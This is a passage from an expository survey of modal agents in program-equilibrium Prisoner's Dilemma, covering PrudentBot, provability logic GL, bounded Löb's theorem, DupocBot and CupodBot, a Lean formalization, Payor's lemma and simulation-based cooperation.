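| PrudentBot | □q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r) | 1 |

CliqueBot is not a modal agent. The letters in a modal agent's formula stand only for the opponent's moves, so a modal agent makes the same move against any two opponents that PA proves to behave alike. CliqueBot cooperates with itself but defects against a copy with an extra comment, even though the comment doesn't change the copy's behaviour.

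A match between modal agents is a system of equations. When PrudentBot plays FairBot, let p be PrudentBot's cooperation, q FairBot's cooperation, and r FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot. The equations are:

- p ↔ □q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r)
- q ↔ □p
- r ↔ □⊥

The third equation is needed because PrudentBot's definition mentions DefectBot. Agents of higher rank require more of these side matches, but each involves an agent of lower rank, so the list is finite. Every letter on the right-hand sides lies inside a box, so by the fixed point theorem the system has a solution in letterless formulas, unique up to provable equivalence.

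### Settling matches by height

To solve the equations above, we first substitute □⊥ for r. This turns ¬□⊥ → ¬r into the tautology ¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥, so PrudentBot's second condition holds at every height. The remaining equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. At height 0 every box is true, so p and q are both true. They are then true at height 1, because they hold at every lower height. The same argument applies at each greater height, so both agents cooperate.

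Against CooperateBot, q and r are true at every height, so □q always holds and ¬□⊥ → ¬r reduces to □⊥. PrudentBot's move is therefore □□⊥, which is true at heights 0 and 1 and false from height 2 up. The table gives the first-named agent's move in each match.

| Match | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above | Formula | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | ¬⊥ | C |
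| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | □⊥ | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | ¬⊥ | C |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | ¬⊥ | C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | □⊥ | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | □□⊥ | D |

An agent's actual move is the one it makes at every sufficiently large height. The low heights correspond to false suppositions. At height 0, for example, the supposition is that PA is inconsistent and so proves everything, which makes FairBot cooperate even with DefectBot. The low heights still affect the result, because PA can prove only what holds at every height.

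This is why PrudentBot needs PA+1. If it used PA for both conditions, its move against DefectBot would still be □⊥, so to cooperate with itself it would need a PA-proof of ¬□⊥, PA's consistency statement. No such proof exists, so two such agents would defect against each other.

### Soundness, completeness and unexploitability

The match table relies only on the easy half of Solovay's first theorem, arithmetical soundness. GL proves that the letterless formulas solve the equations of a match, so by soundness PA proves it too. PA also proves that the agents' moves satisfy the equations, because the equations follow from the agents' definitions. Since solutions are unique in PA too, PA proves that each move is equivalent to its letterless formula. PA's theorems are true, so each agent cooperates exactly when its formula is true, and the calculation by height determines whether it is.

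Completeness plays no part in this argument. LaVictoire and colleagues refer readers to a book by George Boolos and an article by Per Lindström for provability logic, and they do not cite Solovay. *A primer on provability logic* states the completeness theorem, but mainly as a convenience. With it, researchers who know that PA's provability predicate obeys some general law can infer that GL proves that law without remembering GL's axioms.

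By completeness, if GL does not prove the formula for an agent's cooperation or defection in a match, PA does not prove that the agent takes that action. PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot corresponds to ¬□□⊥, which fails at heights 0 and 1, so PA does not prove it. PA+1 does not prove it either, because its extra axiom ¬□⊥ is true at height 1, where ¬□□⊥ is false. PA+2 does prove it. These formulas are all letterless, so the simple case of completeness is enough.

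Claims about every possible opponent need sentence letters. Let q stand for the statement that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates exactly when □q holds, so the claim that it is unexploitable is □q → q. This formula is an axiom of S but not a theorem of GL, so it is true for every opponent, although PA does not prove it for some of them. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that a given opponent does not exploit FairBot only if it proves that this opponent cooperates with FairBot.

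For DefectBot, the claim becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is PA's consistency statement. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* discusses the same difficulty. Showing that the agent defects requires showing that no proof exists, but an inconsistent theory proves everything. PA+1 settles the DefectBot case, but no PA+n covers all opponents. If an opponent's move is □ⁿ⊥, the claim is □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, which fails at height n, where the axiom of PA+n is true.

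### What rank-0 agents can do

PrudentBot has to refer to another agent, in its case DefectBot, because no agent of rank 0 can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Let X be an agent of rank 0 with formula φ(q), and suppose that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, and by D1, PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates. So PA proves that q is true in this match, just as it does when X plays CooperateBot. X's formula refers to nothing else, so X must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

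This result requires the cooperation with FairBot to be mutual. The agent with formula ¬□q cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so it defects against CooperateBot. Against FairBot, its move is ¬□□⊥, which is true, so it cooperates. But FairBot's move is □⊥, which is false, so FairBot defects and the agent gets 0.

*Is there only one FairBot?* raises the question of whether FairBot is the only unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself. A discussion reply whose author used the AI model Claude partly confirms that it is. If an unexploitable agent's formula has no boxes inside other boxes, it must be equivalent to one of ⊥, □⊥, □q ∧ ¬□⊥ and □q. Of these, only □q, FairBot's formula, makes an agent cooperate with itself.

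The answer is no when boxes are nested, and the reply's counterexample is □□q. This agent cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Against itself, its move satisfies p ↔ □□p, so p is true at height 0 and then at every greater height, and the agent cooperates. It is also unexploitable. PA proves only true sentences, so if □□q is true, then □q is true, and so is q.

PrudentBot nevertheless treats this agent differently from FairBot. The □□q agent's move against DefectBot is □□⊥, so PrudentBot cooperates only if PA+1 proves ¬□□⊥. That sentence is the consistency statement of PA+1 itself. In full, the match goes as follows:

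| Agent | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 and above | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | C | C | D | D | D | □□⊥ |
| The □□q agent | C | C | C | C | D | □□□□⊥ |

Both agents defect, although each cooperates with itself and with FairBot. Replacing PA+1 with PA+2 in PrudentBot's definition solves the problem, because PA+2 proves ¬□□⊥. LaVictoire and colleagues had already pointed out that using a stronger theory for this condition lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it exploitable.

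### Obstacles to an optimal agent

No agent can do better than all others against every opponent, because for any agent X, some opponent defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. Restricting the opponents to modal agents excludes those that recognize X by its code, but three other obstacles remain.

A modal agent can reward or punish its opponent for behaviour in some other match. TrollBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot. It would cooperate with PrudentBot only if □□⊥ were true, which it is not, so it defects. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

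A different problem arises with JustBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot looks for a proof of the same sentence, so the two make the same move against every opponent. The best response to FairBot is to cooperate. But JustBot would also cooperate with a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code, and that program would defect against JustBot and get 3. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents cannot distinguish JustBot from FairBot.

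The remaining obstacle is that a modal agent's formula has only finitely many nested boxes. For each number K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates if this formula holds, where q is its opponent's cooperation:

¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → q)

The first part makes WaitFairBot_K defect against everyone at heights 0 to K, just as DefectBot does. Any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot does so at every height from some n upwards. If K is at least n, X also defects against WaitFairBot_K at height K, because X's move there depends only on what its opponent does at lower heights, where WaitFairBot_K and DefectBot are indistinguishable. But at heights above K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates only if X cooperates at height K. WaitFairBot_K therefore defects at every height, so mutual cooperation is impossible.

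A FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) instead of PA achieves mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K, but not with WaitFairBots that have larger values of K. Strengthening PrudentBot's theory one step at a time has the same limitation.

LaVictoire thinks that anyone trying to win is unlikely to submit TrollBot or a similar agent, and that a bounded version of PrudentBot would be a reasonable program to submit. He leaves open whether a useful definition of optimality is possible despite these obstacles. He suggests allowing agents whose definitions quantify over other agents, which would remove these obstacles but might create new ones. Such definitions would go beyond GL, which has no quantifiers, and the calculation by height would no longer settle every match.

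## Arbital's guide and the move to bounded proof search, 2015 to 2026

The modal agents of 2013 and 2014 act on an oracle's answers about what is provable, so nobody can run them. Researchers later explained the theory of these agents to newcomers and then tried to replace the oracle with a bounded proof search.

### Arbital's guide

Arbital was a website that explained topics in mathematics and AI alignment. Three of its pages, unsigned in the archived copies, lead from the axioms of GL to modal agents. Arbital's *Provability logic* covers the axioms and rules, then Kripke models, realizations and fixed points. One of its exercises is to show in GL that if PA proves of even one sentence that PA cannot refute it, then PA is inconsistent.

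Arbital's *Solovay's theorems of arithmetical adequacy for GL* states soundness, completeness and uniform completeness, with the proof of completeness on a separate page. It omits Solovay's second theorem and the system S. The omission matters for Arbital's *Modal combat* because an agent there cooperates if the formula for its move is true, whether or not PA proves it.

The worked example on that page gets this point wrong. It plays FairBot against the ¬□q agent from the previous section. The page gives that agent's move as ¬[□⊥ ∨ (□□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥)], which simplifies to ¬□□⊥ because □⊥ implies □□⊥. This formula is true, although GL does not prove it, but the author calls it arithmetically false and infers that FairBot defects. FairBot does defect, but because its own move is □⊥, which is false.

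Two other statements on the page need correcting. The author first defines an agent's rank by its layers of simpler agents, and later by its number of nested boxes. These measures differ, since the □□q agent has two nested boxes but rank 0 under the first definition. The same agent is a counterexample to the claim that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, because FairBot achieves mutual cooperation with it and PrudentBot does not.

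Researchers around MIRI also used GL to state modal UDT, a version of the decision procedure they call updateless decision theory. The agent considers the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, checks its actions in a fixed order. It takes the first action for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome", or a default action if there is no such proof. Suppose that only action 2 leads to the good outcome, but the agent checks action 1 first. A proof that action 1 leads to the good outcome would then amount to a proof that the agent does not take action 1. So if a stands for "the agent takes action 1", a ↔ □¬a. The solution is □⊥, which is false, and the agent correctly takes action 2. No such procedure succeeds on every problem, because for any procedure one can construct a problem that rewards only agents who act differently from it.

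In an unsigned comment under *Modal combat*, someone who apparently worked on these questions at MIRI concluded that there is probably no deeply useful notion of optimality for modal agents. The commenter had turned to logical inductors and no longer considered modal combat an essential part of MIRI's research. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a logical inductor as a procedure that gives arithmetical sentences prices, which serve as probabilities, and revises them as a slower process proves theorems. No efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices. An agent that has not yet proved what its opponent will do could use the prices to estimate it.

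### Why GL does not cover programs that halt

A program that has to act must eventually stop searching for proofs. Let □ₖA mean that A has a proof of at most k symbols, and let FairBotₖ cooperate exactly when it finds such a proof that its opponent cooperates. If p is "FairBotₖ cooperates with itself", PA proves □ₖp → p. Löb's theorem requires □p → p, which is stronger, because p might have only proofs longer than k symbols. Andrew Critch, then a researcher at MIRI, raised this problem in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*. His main complaint about the 2014 paper was that its agents are not algorithms.

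In that paper, LaVictoire and colleagues wrote that with the right parameters, all their theorems would hold for ordinary programs. Critch had heard the same view from several people. He writes in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was somewhat suspicious, since some claims are hard to write up because they are false.

### A bounded version of Löb's theorem

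Critch (2016) supplied a proof for the simplest agents, and the journal version followed as Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. The theorem concerns a formula p(k) about a number k, which is also the limit on proof length:

If PA proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k above some number, then PA proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

The theorem applies to PA and its extensions if the proof system meets four conditions:

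- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols.
- It can introduce and expand abbreviations.
- If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that fact in at most a fixed multiple of n symbols.

The last condition is D3 with a limit on length. The proof follows Löb's own, but with two limits. Let m be short for (log k)², which is far smaller than k when k is large. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula L(k) that is equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most m symbols, then p(k)". The system then proves each of these lines for all sufficiently large k:

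1. □ₘL(k) → □ₖp(k). A proof of L(k) with at most m symbols yields a slightly longer proof of □ₘL(k). Together they give a proof of p(k), which is still shorter than k.
2. □ₘL(k) → p(k), from line 1 and the supposition.
3. L(k), from line 2 and the definition of L(k).
4. □ₘL(k). Lines 1 to 3 prove L(k) for all large k at once. To obtain the case for one particular k, it is enough to write in that number, which takes about log k symbols, so the whole proof fits within m.
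5. p(k), from lines 2 and 4.

Line 4 shows why the theorem needs a formula with a parameter. The general proof has a fixed length, so it fits within the limit m once m is large enough.

The theorem also holds if the supposition uses a smaller limit f(k) instead of k, as long as f(k) eventually exceeds every multiple of log k. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) requires f(k) to exceed only some positive multiple of log k, which is too weak. If the limit is too small to write out p(k), then p(k) has no proof within it, and the supposition holds trivially even when p(k) is false.

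For FairBotₖ against itself, let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If this sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so the supposition holds. The two programs therefore cooperate when k is above some threshold. Critch extends the result to a broad class of opponents, roughly those that cooperate with any program whose cooperation is easy enough to verify. In 2022, Critch and colleagues still considered it unclear whether existing results in logic could establish bounded versions of all the modal agents.

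Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected that the threshold might be a non-standard number, larger than every ordinary one, in which case no real program could reach it. This objection seems mistaken, because the theorem asserts that the threshold exists as an ordinary number before any reasoning inside PA begins. The threshold's size is a more serious difficulty. Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem and suggests starting modestly, by running bounded searches in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

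### DupocBot and CupodBot

Critch and colleagues renamed FairBotₖ DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and introduced its counterpart CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". Both search for proofs of at most k symbols:

- DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.
- CupodBot defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates.

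The limit k on proof length can change the outcome even in trivial matches. CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot when k = 10, because every proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. When k = 10⁹, it finds a proof and defects.

For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, while two DupocBots cooperate. This is surprising because CupodBot looks like the friendlier program, as it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. Both results follow from the bounded Löb theorem, because in each case a short enough proof of the outcome would bring that outcome about. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what two DupocBots would do, and around 95% guessed that the proof search would find nothing and both programs would defect.

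The unbounded version of the match between the two programs is easy to settle in GL. Let p mean that DupocBot cooperates and q that CupodBot cooperates, so that p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□¬p. At height 0, p is true and q is false, and at every greater height these values are reversed. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome for bounded searches with large k, but could not prove it. With the bound, each program's move depends on exactly which proofs fit within k symbols. They considered a symmetry argument, since exchanging C and D turns each program's definition into the other's. But this does not exchange the letters inside the proof checker, which may treat them differently.

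Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, removed the obstacle by choosing a suitable proof system. They add two constants to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They measure a proof's length by its number of symbols, counting every symbol equally. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof then produces another proof of the same length. Sentences also have to refer to programs, and the exchange would leave an ordinary code number unchanged. They therefore construct program names that contain the action constants, so that the exchange turns a name for DupocBot into a name for CupodBot.

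DupocBot looks for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot". The exchange turns this sentence into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot tries to prove. With the same limit k, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate even though the system had proved that it defects, which is impossible because the system proves only true sentences. So both searches fail, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This outcome holds for every k, not just large k. The argument settles the problem for this proof system, but not for systems that treat C and D asymmetrically.

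### What the Lean library proves

Duclaux and colleagues checked these results in the proof assistant Lean 4, building on Saitou and Noguchi's library of mathematical logic. An earlier formalization, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), covered nine programs, and its automated pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes without help. The new library has about 159,000 lines, mostly written by agents based on Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and Lean checked every proof.

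About 96,000 of those lines prove the bounded form of D3. Critch had assumed that the work needed to verify a proof grows linearly with the proof's length. The library proves a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for its own proof system. This is enough because the argument requires verifying only proofs whose length is a power of log k, and for large k the sixteenth power of such a length is still smaller than k. The bounded Löb theorem and DupocBot's cooperation with itself therefore hold in this system without further assumptions.

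The library also corrects a claim by Critch and colleagues that their agent DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". The sentence DIMCID tries to prove is equivalent to p ∨ q, so p ↔ □ₖ(p ∨ q). A proof of p easily yields a proof of p ∨ q, which makes DIMCID defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, DIMCID therefore defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, once k is large enough.

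For a library of twelve programs, Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of 69 of the 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own limit, that another program's search fails, which is not always possible. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proved sentence would be false. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof of that fact fits within k symbols.

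The nine undecided matches lead to an open problem about consistency. For each number n, the system proves that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, because this is a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such a consistency proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. In each of the nine matches, if the program found the proof it needs, the system would also have a consistency proof of roughly that length. The library proves the outcome in either case.

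The same problem affects a bounded PrudentBot, which Duclaux and colleagues define with one limit k for both of its searches.

| Match | Outcome | Holds for |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot against DefectBot | D, D | every k |
| DupocBot against CupodBot | D, C | every k |
| DupocBot against DupocBot | C, C | large k |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | D, C | large k |
| PrudentBot against DupocBot | D, D or C, C | depends on the open problem |
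| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | D, D or C, C | depends on the open problem |

So PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot carries over from the unbounded theory, but its cooperation with itself and with FairBot carries over only conditionally. The original PrudentBot relied on PA+1 to prove that a search fails. Duclaux and colleagues point out that with bounded searches, the only available substitute for a stronger system is a larger limit.

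### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem. As stated by Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, his lemma is:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by supposition.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
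6. x, from lines 5 and 3.

Line 4 is already the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, but the proof does not use that theorem, D3, or a self-referential sentence from the diagonal lemma.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch interprets □x → x as the statement that the group is trustworthy: if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. If each member cooperates exactly when PA proves this statement, then x ↔ □(□x → x), and by Payor's lemma everyone cooperates. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, he estimates that such proofs are about three times shorter or simpler than proofs that use Löb's theorem.

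In GL the lemma adds nothing, because Löb's axiom makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x. Its advantage is in weaker logics. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, meaning every logic with D1 and D2, whereas Löb's theorem fails in some theories that assign probabilities to their own sentences. Abram Demski proves a probabilistic version in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, though he was not sure that its assumptions were reasonable.

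### Simulation instead of proof

Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2019 that programs could cooperate with less computation by running each other's code. His program is the simulating agent from the previous section, which cooperates with probability ε without simulating its opponent. When two copies meet, each level of simulation is the last with probability ε, so there are 1/ε levels on average, or 100 if ε is 0.01. The innermost program cooperates, and every program above it copies that move. The drawback is that the program also cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

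By contrast, the proof search that Critch and colleagues analyse goes through all strings in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Levine reports that proponents of simulation also consider it more robust and easier to understand. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have since worked out which equilibria simulation-based programs can reach, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025).

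Critch and colleagues reply that their theorems do not depend on the order of the search. If both DupocBots tried the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. *Acausal normalcy* adds that nested simulations can exhaust a computer's memory, while a proof can avoid the nesting by referring to itself. Critch and colleagues are right that a short proof is quick to check, but a program must first find it, and the right proof depends on how the opponent is written. They acknowledge this trade-off between speed and tolerance for differently written opponents. They conjectured that two DupocBots with a heuristic search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and left building them as an open problem. The outcomes in the Lean library do not settle the conjecture, because Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs would do without running their searches,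 which they consider computationally impractical.
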